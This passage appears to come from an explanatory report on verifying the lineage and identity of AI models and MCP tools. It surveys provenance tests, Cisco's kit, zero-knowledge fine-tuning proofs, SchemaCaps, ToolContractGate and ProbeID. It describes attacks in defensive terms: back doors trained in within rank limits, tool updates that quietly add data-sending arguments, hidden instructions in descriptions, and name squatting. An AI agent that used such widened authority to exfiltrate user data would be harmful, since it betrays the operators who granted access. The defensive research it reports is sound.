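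The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance, so they must all have the same average distance. But in the paper's measurements, a model resembles its grandparent less than its parent, so strictly speaking the theorem covers only the closest ancestor. A second theorem shows when the method finds exactly the right set. It requires every ancestor to be closer than every unrelated candidate by some gap *δ*, and the number of prompts needed grows with 1/*δ*².

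The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorems. They used 455 models whose publishers had declared their origins. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96 per cent of cases and returned 2.1 candidates on average. It used 100,000 prompts per model. Results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the case, which is many more than the 3,000 that Nikolić and colleagues used.

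In a comparison on Bench-A, the new method stayed above 95 per cent accuracy as unrelated candidates were added, while four older methods became less accurate. One of the four was the test by Nikolić and colleagues, but it was run separately on each candidate instead of in the form they designed for lists. The comparison therefore shows that repeated testing reduces accuracy more than it shows any weakness in the older measures of similarity.

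The paper also proposes using the first round's p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score" in legal disputes. The score averaged above 0.85 for models unrelated to any in the pool and close to zero for derived ones. A high score shows only that no candidate stood out, which could also be true of a heavily modified copy. If the test's assumptions held exactly, unrelated models would average about 0.5. The higher average suggests that the assumptions did not hold for these pools, though here the deviation made false accusations less likely.

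### A written definition of descent

These studies mostly relied on publishers' declarations to decide which models were related. To make such labels consistent, Cisco, the networking company, has published a written definition, the Model Provenance Constitution. It counts two models as related only if a chain of derivation connects their trained weights:

| Relation between two models | Descent? |
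|---|---|
| One began its training from the other's trained weights | Yes |
| One learned from the other as its teacher (*distillation*) | Yes |
| Quantization, pruning, merging or format conversion | Yes |
| A byte-for-byte copy | Yes |
| Any chain of the above | Yes |
| The same design trained again from scratch, such as Llama 2 and Open LLaMA | No |
| Two sizes from one family, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B | No |
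| Similar names but separate training on different text, such as T5 and mT5 | No |
| The same tokenizer | No |
| The same architecture, dimensions, random seed or training objective | No |

Under this definition, Dana's quantized model descends from the base model, and so would a copy in another file format. The two GPT-2 models are unrelated, however often their outputs match.

Distillation differs from the other modifications because the student need not receive any of the teacher's weights. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary training on text that another model wrote. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic training data makes this distinction less clear and expects to revise the definition.

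When the evidence is unclear, the definition treats two models as independent. Cisco argues that a false claim of descent can immediately lead to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while later reviews may catch a missed relationship. This rule suits a dispute over copying, but a firm searching for models that inherited a back door might prefer the opposite rule, since checking an unrelated model takes little effort.

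A model's brand name is not good evidence for or against its descent from another model. *Models Don't Have Passports*, another Cisco paper, notes that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family use weights from Alibaba's Qwen, while others use Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

The definition accompanies a free program, the Model Provenance Kit, which compares models' downloaded weights rather than their answers. It first compares their configuration files. Cisco says that models with identical architecture specifications "can be confidently classified as related", which seems to contradict its definition. It adds that ambiguous cases, such as two models built to the same template but perhaps trained separately, go to a second stage. The announcement doesn't explain how the program distinguishes these ambiguous cases from the ones it classifies confidently.

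The second stage combines five measurements of the weights:

| Measurement | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding geometry | How the vectors that represent different tokens lie in relation to one another |
| Embedding size | The lengths of those vectors, which partly reflect how common each word was in training |
| Normalization layers | Small layers that rescale the numbers passing through the model and change little in fine-tuning |
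| Energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Direct comparison | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

If the program can't compute one of these, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the others. It produces a score between 0 and 1, and in Cisco's evaluation a score above 0.70 counted as descent.

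The program also measures tokenizer similarity but reports it separately and leaves it out of the score. StableLM and Pythia, for instance, use the same tokenizer although neither descends from the other. Including tokenizer similarity in the score would make false alarms more likely for such pairs.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, chosen to include difficult cases. Cisco reports that the kit misclassified four pairs. It identified every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model, and neither shared tokenizers nor Open LLaMA caused errors. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives Cisco's figures as 98.1 per cent precision and 94.6 per cent recall, which correspond to three related pairs missed and one unrelated pair wrongly classed as related.

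Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes in architecture, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide. These changes could explain the three misses, but not the fourth error, in which the kit judged two unrelated models to be related.

One false alarm in 56 is a rate of 1.8 per cent, but with so few pairs the true rate for similar cases could be almost 10 per cent. At 1.8 per cent, searching the kit's database of about 150 base models would produce two or three false matches on average. The actual number should be lower, because most of the database will look less like the suspect model than Cisco's difficult pairs did. Still, a firm should treat a match from such a search as a lead to investigate.

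### A dispute over normalization layers

A public dispute in South Korea shows the risk of comparing models without a baseline. On January 1, 2026, the chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between parts of the two models' normalization layers. The claim was serious because Upstage was taking part in a government-supported project that required companies to train their models from scratch.

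Upstage held a public meeting the next day. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) and called the similarity a statistical illusion. He accepted that a model trained from scratch may borrow ideas about architecture but may not reuse another model's trained weights.

Sionic AI later published a second analysis that largely conceded the statistical point. The original argument had relied on a *cosine similarity* of 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that normalization weights in many models are mostly positive and close in value, which makes almost any two lists of them look similar.

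For example, the invented lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting the average of 1.0 from every number changes the similarity to −1, the lowest possible value. Sionic AI concluded that a figure of 0.99 is meaningful only in comparison with other pairs of models. Nikolić and colleagues use unrelated controls to provide such a comparison. Cisco's kit also measures normalization layers, but it combines the result with four other measurements.

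Similarity also can't show which model came first. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, describe an attacker who obtains a close relative of a successful model, such as its grandparent, and claims to have created the parent. An agreement score can't refute this claim because it is the same in both directions. Their method checks whether the knowledge lost or altered in fine-tuning fits the change in the weights. They prove that a true child must pass this check, but they don't prove that every model that passes is a true child. The method also needs the parent's weights from before training, which they assume a model-sharing platform has kept safe. A dated signature on each model's hash would at least show who had which file first.

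### Proving that a modification stayed within limits

Evidence that one model descends from another doesn't show what the developer changed. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a model differs from a trusted base only within agreed limits, without revealing the model's weights.

The base model's provider and the developer who fine-tunes it each publish a *commitment*, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the difference between the two sets of weights obeys a rule chosen by the verifier:

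| Limit | What it restricts | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squares | Adds up the changes with random plus and minus signs, several times, and requires every total to be small |
| Rank | The complexity of the change to a weight matrix, which must be a sum of at most *r* simple patterns | Compares the actual change with the claimed patterns at a random point |
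| Sparsity | The number of weights that change | Compares random combinations of all the weights with the same combinations of the declared changes |

The rank limit suits LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and makes only low-rank changes. A developer who claims a rank-8 update, for example, must prove that the rank is no higher than 8. Such limits also keep the proofs short. Shang, Yu and Chen show that without such structure, a proof of this kind with a purely statistical guarantee would have to grow in proportion to the model's size.

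In 500 trials of each attack, the prototype rejected every update of rank 16 presented as rank 8, and every update that changed 500 weights instead of 100. It rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit. It raised no false alarms in 500 honest trials of each kind.

The norm result is hard to reconcile with the method as described. With the stated settings of 40 random sums and an error rate of 0.005, the paper's formula sets the threshold for each sum at 4.4 times the norm limit. An update 1.5 times the limit would exceed this threshold in only about one trial in eight. A lower threshold would catch more violations but would also reject some honest updates. The norm test therefore needs independent confirmation. The rank and sparsity tests don't have this problem, although the prototype simulates part of the cryptography.

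Shang, Yu and Chen also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model with rank-8 LoRA. The proof for the whole model took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weight changes. When they lowered the permitted rank to 4, the verifier rejected every attention layer that LoRA had modified. In the layers subject to a norm limit, the largest change was 2.9, close to the limit of 3.0, so a slightly different honest run might have failed.

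Quantization would be a problem for Dana because it shifts nearly every weight by a small amount, which breaks a sparsity limit and almost certainly a rank limit. She could prove that her fine-tuned model obeyed the rule before she quantized it, but somebody would still have to check the quantized file against that model. Shang, Yu and Chen list mixed-precision updates as an extension still to be developed.

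Even a valid proof doesn't show that a change is harmless. A norm limit of *ε* means the model's outputs can move by at most *Lε*, where *L* measures how strongly the outputs can respond to a change in the weights. But if *L* were 100, a norm limit of 3 would allow the outputs to move by up to 300, and a much smaller shift can make a model choose a different token.

A rank limit also leaves an attacker room to do harm. In the GPT-2 trial, a rank-8 change to one attention matrix of 768 by 768 weights involved 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 adjustable numbers, or almost 590,000 across the 48 matrices. Honest developers use these numbers to teach a model a new task, but an attacker can use them to train in a back door. Shang, Yu and Chen acknowledge that their proofs restrict the weights but not the behaviour, and recommend testing the behaviour too. A rank-8 update that made Invoice Reader misread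 one supplier's invoices would pass the same proof check as one that taught it to read dates.

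## Asking only whether an update grants more authority

A proof about fine-tuning limits how far a model's weights may move. For a tool that an agent calls, a firm can instead check what a new version allows the agent to do. When the accounting firm approved Invoice Reader 1.4, it accepted certain uses of the tool. If version 1.5 allows nothing more, the firm has arguably already consented to it, and a new approval request would waste an employee's time. If version 1.5 allows more, someone should decide whether to accept it.

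This standard lets bug fixes and new restrictions through without an approval request, whereas pinning stops every change. People may also read approval requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. But the firm checks a tool's permissions and not its behavior, so an update can still misuse authority that the user granted long ago.

### A command tool with a new argument

*SchemaCaps*, by three researchers in France, starts with a real update to Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the agent could supply only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, which takes any text and sets which program interprets the command.

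The update can undermine a firm's filter on the agent's commands, although a developer would consider the update safe because every call that worked before still works. The filter may have been written for only one shell. Another shell may have different commands for deleting files, or may interpret the same text differently, so the filter would no longer determine what can run. The new argument matters much less to a user without a filter, because an agent that can run any command can usually start another shell anyway.

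The researchers examined eight MCP clients, developer kits and scanners as of 30 September 2026 to see whether any would prompt the user about such a change. They ran four against a server that altered its `read_file` tool mid-session. The tool kept its name and description but lost a sandbox restriction and gained `webhookUrl`, an address it could send data to.

| Product | Evidence | What happens when a schema widens |
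|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python developer kits | Ran them | They pass on the new definition without comparing it with the old one |
| Vercel AI SDK | Ran it | The same, unless the developer turns on a check that reports any change |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Ran it | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |
| VS Code | Read its source code | The approval stays, because it is tied to the tool's name |
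| Claude Code | Read its documentation | Approval rules match the tool's name |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Read their documentation | Unknown |

The behaviour of six products could be determined, and none of them prompted for a new approval. The documentation of the other two mentions no such check, but both are closed products and may behave differently from their documentation.

### Compatibility and authority

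A tool's schema *S* defines the set of calls that the tool accepts, written [*S*]. An update from *S* to *S*′ is *backward compatible* if

[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′],

which means that the new version accepts every call the old one did. It may accept any number of other calls as well.

To find out whether authority has grown, the researchers look only at the arguments that carry it. These are arguments whose values can change the target of an action, send data somewhere, switch to another account or change how something runs. `shell` and `webhookUrl` qualify, but a limit on the number of search results doesn't. If *K* is the set of these arguments, *π*<sub>K</sub>[*S*] is the set of all combinations of values that they can take in accepted calls. An update is *non-amplifying* if

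*π*<sub>K</sub>[*S*′] ⊆ *π*<sub>K</sub>[*S*],

which means that the old version already allowed every combination the new one allows.

The two inclusions run in opposite directions, and an update can satisfy either one without the other. Suppose Invoice Reader 1.4 takes a single argument, `subfolder`, which must be "paid" or "unpaid", and rejects all others:

| Change in version 1.5 | Backward compatible? | Non-amplifying? |
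|---|---|---|
| `subfolder` must be "unpaid" | No | Yes |
| `subfolder` can be any folder on the computer | Yes | No |
| An optional `currency` argument | Yes | Yes, if `currency` carries no authority |
| A compulsory `send_to` address | No | No |

In the first row, the permitted values shrink from {paid, unpaid} to {unpaid}. The client program adopts the new schema without requiring approval, although an agent that requests the paid invoices will get an error. In the second row, the new schema permits values that the old one did not. The client hides the tool from the agent and blocks calls to it until the user approves the new version or sets a tighter policy.

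The `currency` argument is harder because the client has to decide what a missing argument means. If the caller leaves an argument out, the tool uses the default declared in the schema. If there is none, the server decides the value, which the researchers write as ⊥. Version 1.4 rejected any currency, so the only possible value was ⊥. Version 1.5 allows ⊥ or any text, so the set of possible values has grown and the client asks the user.

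The firm can avoid this question by adding `currency` to the client's list of harmless arguments. By default there is no list, and the client treats every argument as carrying authority, a mode the researchers call *label-free*. This mode leads to needless questions, but an attacker gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name.

The client also asks for approval if the server's identity changes, if the tool no longer declares itself read-only, or if the old schema contains conditions that link several arguments. Checking each argument separately could miss a change to those conditions. For example, a tool might require either an `id` or a `full_path`. If an update requires neither, each argument can still take the same values as before, but the caller can now omit both and leave the server to choose the target.

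A series of silent updates can't add up to a gain in authority, because each version allows no more than the one before. The researchers proved this with Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that the client compares each pair of schemas correctly, but no program can do so for every possible pair. The comparison tool they used, jsonsubschema, wrongly reported in 4 of 17 probes that one schema was contained in another. They corrected that fault and added a random search for counterexamples, which makes errors less likely but can't rule them out.

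The definition also has a gap that may matter in practice. JSON schemas are *open* by default, meaning they accept arguments they don't list. If an update opens a closed schema, the client prompts the user. But if the schema was already open when the user approved the tool, an update can add `webhookUrl` to the list without a prompt, because the old schema accepted that argument too. The old server may have ignored it, while the new one sends data to the address it contains.

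### How often updates widen a tool's authority

In a pilot study, the researchers installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The servers were MCP's official reference servers and popular third-party ones. Between successive releases, 1,197 tools changed their input schemas, and 580 of these changes were backward compatible. Of the backward-compatible changes, 412 widened the range of at least one argument or allowed unlisted arguments.

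Many of those 412 changes probably don't matter, since the label-free count includes changes such as a higher limit on search results. To find the ones that matter, the researchers searched for argument names that suggested authority, which flagged 84 changes. Two researchers then labelled 176 arguments separately, and the third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found 10 that the name search had missed. At least 76 compatible changes therefore added or widened an argument that carries authority. One of them added a `webhookUrl` argument to Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages.

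The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, and two of those accounted for 62 of the changes. One, which automates mobile devices, added two file-path arguments to 37 tools, which may well have been a single decision by its developers. The sample was not random, and it left out servers that clients reach over HTTP. The pilot shows that some popular servers widen their authority in compatible updates, but not how common this is across MCP.

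The researchers recorded a hash of their study protocol before they collected the releases. They did not deposit it with a third party, so nobody else can confirm that it came first. They also refined the classification after seeing the data.

### How many approvals each rule requires

The researchers counted how often a user of all these servers would have had to approve an existing tool again under different rules:

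| Rule | Approval requests | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps, label-free | 645 | 0 |
| Require backward compatibility | 617 | 412 |

The last two rules produce similar numbers of requests, but mostly about different updates. A client that requires compatibility makes a request when an update breaks old calls, often because the tool has become more restrictive. At most 233 of the 645 SchemaCaps requests concern updates that also trigger a request under the compatibility rule, because the other 412 concern widenings that this rule accepts.

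A simpler rule gives results close to those of SchemaCaps. The client asks for approval unless the old schema already accepted every call that the new one accepts. This rule produces 693 requests. It silently accepted 22 changes for which SchemaCaps asks for approval, including 7 that SchemaCaps classified as widening authority. Most of the reduction in requests compared with pinning therefore comes from accepting restrictions without asking, and the more complex analysis mainly catches a few extra cases.

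The reduction in approvals is smaller when new tools are counted. The releases added 907 tools, which need approval under every rule. With these included, SchemaCaps requires 1,552 approvals, about a quarter fewer than the 2,104 required when pinning the input schema.

SchemaCaps also reduces requests by ignoring descriptions. Of the 2,004 requests under full pinning, 807 were for changes to a tool's description or title alone. Because descriptions can carry hidden instructions, a firm might pin them and apply SchemaCaps only to the schemas, but it would then face at least about 1,450 requests. An attacker could also combine a harmful change in behaviour with a new restriction. SchemaCaps would accept that update silently, while a pin would at least prompt someone to look at it.

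Nobody has measured how many of the 645 requests users would consider unnecessary. The 15 third-party servers produced 605 of them, or about 40 each over 21 months. The researchers acknowledge that this may still be enough to make people approve updates without reading them.

### A harmless field and some missed attacks

The researchers also staged attacks on a server with one tool for sending reports and another for deploying software. They replaced the language model with a script that always obeyed the attacker's instructions. The label-free client stopped all four attacks that relied on a wider schema, such as one that let the agent send reports to any address instead of only to the team.

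The one benign control was an update that added a harmless `priority` field. The label-free client asked about it, which was a false alarm. With `priority` on its list of harmless arguments, the client accepted the update without asking and still stopped all four attacks. When the client relied on argument names to identify authority, it also accepted `priority`, but it missed an attack that let the deployment tool's `env` argument take values other than "test", because the name `env` didn't suggest authority. A fifth attack changed the server's behaviour without changing the schema and succeeded under every rule, including pinning.

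A single benign control can't give a false alarm rate, so the researchers generated 600 artificial schema changes, simple enough that a program could find the right answer by trying every possible value. Of these, 270 did not widen authority, and the label-free client asked about 123 of them, or 46 per cent. With pinning, the client would have asked about all 270. The 46 per cent depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose to generate, so it is not an estimate for real updates. Some of these false alarms are probably due to caution, because the client asks automatically whenever the old schema links several arguments, which was the case for 135 of the 600 changes.

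The other 330 changes widened authority. A compatibility check missed 272 of them, and the version of SchemaCaps that the conference's reviewers saw missed 27. In 24 of those 27, the update removed an argument that had been required or had a default value. Suppose version 1.5 of Invoice Reader no longer has a `subfolder` argument. The server now chooses which invoices to read and might read all of them, even though the tool seems to accept less than before. In the other three cases, the old schema accepted unlisted arguments only if they were of a certain type, and the new schema listed one outside that type.

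The researchers changed the rule so that the client asks in both situations. The revised rule missed none of the 330 changes, and none of 333 in a second set from the same generator. However, a check they had run on the pilot data also failed to account for removed arguments, so it could not have exposed the error. Because the same team wrote the rule, the generator and the checks, other mistakes could have gone undetected in the same way.

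### Checking each call against a contract

SchemaCaps compares two versions of a tool when an update arrives. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) instead compares every call with a contract the operator has approved. The contract records the tool's name, its permitted versions, its input schema, the access rights a caller needs and the strongest side effect allowed, on a scale from read-only through write to destructive. A program runs ten checks on each call and returns a decision to allow it, allow it with a warning, hold it for review or block it. The software that runs the agent must then carry out the decision.

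Some of these checks reject only increases in authority. If the contract permits writing, a read-only call passes but a destructive one fails. The version check is stricter. Like a pin, it would reject calls to Invoice Reader 1.5 until the operator listed that version. The contract also offers some protection after an upgrade. If an operator permitted the new Desktop Commander but kept the old closed schema in the contract, any call using `shell` would fail the input check.

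Gupta constructed 35 unsafe calls and 10 safe ones to test the program. It blocked 29 of the unsafe calls, held three for review and let three through with a warning. It allowed all ten safe calls, which covered a range of harmless variations, such as a caller with more access rights than it needed. Checking the input schema alone caught only eight of the unsafe calls.

The perfect score shows that the checks work as written, because each unsafe call broke a condition that the program tests. Even if the ten safe calls had been a random sample of real ones, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of about 30 per cent. *ToolContractGate* reports 900 evaluations, but these are the same 45 calls under 20 settings.

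The program also relies on each call's declared side effect and skips that check if the declaration is missing. Gupta acknowledges that the program would also miss a change made only in the server's code, as in the Daily Wallpaper attack.

### The precedent of browser extensions

Browsers already check whether an update gives an extension more authority. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. To decide, the browser compares the warnings for the permissions the user has granted with the warnings for those the new version requests, according to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*. Adding permission to store data doesn't disable the extension, because that permission has no warning. Adding access to maps.google.com doesn't disable it either if the extension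 can already read every google.com site.

Chrome permissions that trigger no warning play the same role as SchemaCaps's list of harmless arguments. Chrome's developers can maintain one list for everybody because they define all the permissions. MCP server developers define their own arguments, so somebody has to classify them for each server.

The two systems also treat restrictions differently. Suppose an extension drops a permission in version 2 and restores it in version 3. Chrome doesn't prompt users who installed version 1, because it keeps a record of every permission they have granted and not revoked. A SchemaCaps client adopts the narrower schema at version 2, so it would prompt for approval again at version 3. Chrome's approach avoids repeating a prompt that users have already accepted, but it would also let a new owner of the extension restore a permission that users approved years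 earlier without a new prompt.

Even a rule about permissions can raise false alarms. Palant (2017), in *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, describes a test version of Firefox that asked users to approve an update even though it reduced the extension's permissions. Chrome can disable an extension on a user's second computer after an update that added no permissions. According to Chromium, this happens when the browser has a record of which version the user approved on the first computer but not of that version's permissions.

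An honest developer can also lose users by making a justified request. In *Losing 50000 Chrome extension users*, Maddock describes how he added permissions in an update, lost users who did not accept them, and reversed the change. He made the permissions optional, so that the extension would ask for them only when it needed them. He thinks most of the people he lost had probably not used the extension for some time. Refusing an update has milder consequences in Firefox, where users can keep using the previous version, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*.

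Attackers have found ways to do harm without asking for more permissions. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* describes dormant code in a popular extension that could collect the names of the websites a user visited. The extension's maintainers could have switched the code on in an ordinary update without requesting new permissions. There is no evidence that they did.

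Koi's *4 million browsers infected* reports a real case of this attack. Koi, a company that sells security monitoring, traced five extensions that had behaved legitimately for years and had more than 300,000 installations. In mid-2024, an automatic update made them download and run new code every hour and send users' browsing histories to outside servers. Koi does not say whether the update changed the extensions' permissions, but if it had triggered a new permission warning, Chrome would have disabled the extensions until their users accepted it.

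An extension that can already read every website needs no further permission to spy on its users. Invoice Reader would be easier to contain if the firm let it open only the invoice folder and blocked its access to the network. An update that copied invoices to an outside address would then need new permission to use the network.

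## Recognising a renamed or migrated artifact by its behaviour

The firm can limit what Invoice Reader may do and still not know whether the tool is Dana's. When she moves it to her company's account, its name changes but its code doesn't, and a squatter can publish different code under the old name. If the firm recognises tools by name, it will reject Dana's tool and accept the squatter's. It can use hashes to recognise the tool only if the files are identical, so it needs other evidence for a new release or a tool that runs on someone else's server.

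### Names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name, and many programs fetch models by this combined name alone. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that once an author deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new holder can then recreate the model's old address and supply different files to every program that still uses it.

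If an author transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. This redirect is good evidence of an honest move, because it exists only if the old account handed the model over. But according to SC Media, if the author later deletes the old account, and someone else registers its name and uploads a model with the same title, users get the new model instead of the redirect. They may not notice, since their requests never fail in between. When an author deletes a model without transferring it, requests fail until somebody takes over the name, which might prompt a user to investigate.

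Unit 42 found orphaned names of this kind in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Its researchers re-registered some of them to demonstrate the attack. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers gained access to the underlying cloud infrastructure. The demonstration shows that the attack works, but not how often attackers use it.

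Security experts recommend pinning a model to a specific commit and keeping a copy in a trusted place. A pinned request either gets the original files or fails, even if someone else now holds the name. This protects users of the old version but doesn't help them decide whether to trust the next one.

A firm needs to know whether an artifact's name still belongs to the same holder. Software sometimes omits this check. VPN Central's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* reports that Google's developer kit for Vertex AI checked that a storage location with the expected name existed, but not that it belonged to the user's own project. An attacker could create the location first and replace the user's model. A later release fixed the flaw.

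A model hub could make such checks easy by giving every account a permanent number and publishing the date the current holder took the name. If Dana's old name reappeared under a new account number, the firm would know that somebody had re-registered it. The firm could not use the record to detect a thief who had broken into Dana's original account, because the number would stay the same.

### An identity that ignores versions

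Another approach is to define an artifact's identity so that routine changes don't affect it. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots controlled by language models. It focuses on *canary deployment*, in which an operator sends a small share of the work to a new software version, watches for problems, and then either rolls it out fully or withdraws it. If a robot's identity is a hash of its software, every such trial changes the identity, and certificates and audit records that refer to the old hash no longer apply. Qin and colleagues estimate that a million self-driving vehicles, each upgraded about once a week, would go through about a million identity changes a week. Certifiers, insurers and regulators would have to record them all.

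They compute the identity as

identity = *H*(prompt ‖ environment policy ‖ runtime policy ‖ capability names ‖ persona ‖ runtime version),

where *H* is the SHA-256 hash function and ‖ joins the items together. A capability is a skill such as "grasp", and the persona is a profile that the operator assigns. The formula includes the names of the capabilities but not their versions.

In Qin and colleagues' worked example, a robot has two capabilities, "grasp" and "place", both at version 1.0.0. The operator upgrades "grasp" to 1.1.0, and the robot's identity hash begins with 1a4bcc4f before, during and after the upgrade. Renaming "grasp" to "grip" without touching its code would have changed the hash. Qin and colleagues say that only changing the names, persona or policies can alter the identity, but their formula also includes the prompt and the runtime version, so upgrading the robot's runtime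 software would alter it too.

Qin and colleagues tested the design on a simulated robot arm. The hash stayed the same through 100 trial upgrades, while a variant that included the versions produced three different hashes in each upgrade. This result follows from the choice of what to hash. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the hash's stability may be true by definition, but respond that the variant shows how a small change in the inputs breaks it.

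A stable identity helps with record-keeping because everything the robot has done stays under one entry, but it isn't evidence that the robot still behaves as it did when it was certified. Qin and colleagues give the example of a later version of "grasp" that applies force more aggressively. The hash would not reveal this, so each upgrade would need separate checks. Even so, they claim that a system certified once can receive any later upgrade under the same certification, as long as its names stay fixed. This seems too strong, since a certifier who tested one version of "grasp" has no evidence about the next. If the firm identified Invoice Reader this way, a rug pull would leave its identity unchanged.

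### An identity that ignores names

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ignores a tool's name and description and compares the tool's answers with those the genuine tool gave when the user approved it. The tests for served models also compare answers, but ProbeID has to choose among several tools that may all have the same description.

When a tool is approved, the program uses the tool's schema to generate a bank of valid test inputs, or *probes*. These include extreme values, each permitted option, and calls with and without the optional fields. The program sends the probes to the trusted tool and stores the answers. In the researchers' main trials, a bank contained up to 512 probes.

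Later, when an agent is about to use a tool, the program secretly picks some of the probes at random and sends them to every candidate. It doesn't need to contact the original tool again, which helps if the old address disappeared in a migration.

Before comparing answers, the program removes twelve named fields that normally vary from call to call, including `timestamp`, `request_id` and `nonce`. It then puts the rest in a standard order and rounds decimals to six places.

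The program then gives each answer a distance between 0 and 1. Suppose Invoice Reader returns a supplier, a total, a currency and a timestamp, and a candidate gets only the total wrong. The program drops the timestamp, and one of the three remaining fields differs, so the distance is 0.33. The candidate's score is its average distance over all the probes. A simpler version, exact equality, counts any difference as 1.

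As with rebuilt packages, removing too much can hide an attack. The twelve listed names include `date`, so if Invoice Reader returned each invoice's date under that name, a squatter could return the wrong dates without affecting its score. In one test by Chen and colleagues, removing the listed fields made 40 altered tools indistinguishable from the originals. Most of these had lost a date, cursor or identifier field.

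A list that is too short makes the genuine tool's answers differ from its own record. When the researchers added ten variable fields with unlisted names to each response, exact equality picked the right tool in only 8 per cent of cases, while the graded distance still picked it in 95 per cent.

The program accepts the closest candidate only if it passes two thresholds. Its distance from the stored answers must not exceed a limit, *τ*, and it must be closer than the runner-up by at least a minimum gap. Otherwise the program abstains and leaves the choice to a person or another check. The released software sets *τ* to 0.5 and the gap to 0.05, which would give these results in some invented cases:

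| Candidates' distances | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.00 and 0.40 | Accepts the closer one |
| 0.00 and 0.02 | Abstains, because the two are too alike |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | Abstains, because neither is close enough |
| 0.40, with no other candidate | Accepts it |

With only one candidate there is no runner-up, so only *τ* applies. A limit of 0.5 would then accept a tool that behaved quite differently from the original. Chen and colleagues used a much tighter limit when they tested this case with an agent. For a tool whose answers never vary, the limit was 0.06 with all 512 probes.

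An honest migration can also make the program abstain. If Dana leaves her old listing online while she launches the new one, both will give the same answers. Chen and colleagues found a real case in MCP's official filesystem server, which offers the same file-reading tool under a current name and a deprecated one. ProbeID abstained in every trial. To tell Dana's two listings apart, the firm would have to check signatures or ownership records.

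ProbeID ignores the tool's name but compares the names of its fields. If Dana renamed `total` to `amount` in the answers, ProbeID would count one missing field and one unexpected field. It also needs candidates with compatible input schemas, so it could not use its stored probes on a new version with renamed arguments.

The two designs therefore respond very differently to the same changes:

| Change to an approved tool | ICAN-Deploy | ProbeID |
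|---|---|---|
| A capability gets a new name but keeps its code | New identity | Match |
| A new version gives the same answers | Same identity | Match |
| A new version returns wrong totals | Same identity | Mismatch, if the probes reveal it |
| A new version returns correct totals but copies invoices to an outside address | Same identity | Match |

Neither design would catch the last change, so the firm would still have to block the tool's network access.

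### How many probes are enough

Suppose a registry holds *n* tools and attackers add *k* squatters, so the program compares up to *n* + *k* candidates. Let *γ* be the margin by which every wrong candidate is further from the stored answers than the right one, on average over all possible probes. The probability of choosing a wrong candidate should stay below *δ*.

With *m* random probes, a candidate's measured average may differ from its true average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability of an error of *ε* or more to 2e^(−2*mε*²). The probability that at least one of the candidates has such an error is therefore no more than

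2(*n* + *k*) e^(−2*mε*²).

The right tool is sure to come out nearest if every error is smaller than half the margin. Setting *ε* = *γ*/2, requiring the expression to be less than *δ* and solving for *m* gives

*m* > (2/*γ*²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/*δ*).

With a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and *δ* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 8 × ln(360), or 47.1, so the program needs 48 probes. It sends each probe to all nine candidates, which makes 432 calls.

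Adding squatters only slowly raises the number of probes needed. With 90 candidates, 66 probes would be enough. A smaller margin requires many more probes. With nine candidates, a margin of 0.1 would require 1,178.

This formula applies to a program that always chooses the nearest candidate. A program that may abstain needs about four times as many probes to be confident of giving an answer. In the example, that is 189 probes, assuming that no squatter gives exactly the same answers as the genuine tool. The result also requires the genuine tool to be among the candidates and each answer to be independent of earlier calls. A tool that keeps a running count breaks the last condition. When Chen and colleagues tested one, the genuine tool did not match its own record until they restarted it in a fresh environment for each set of probes.

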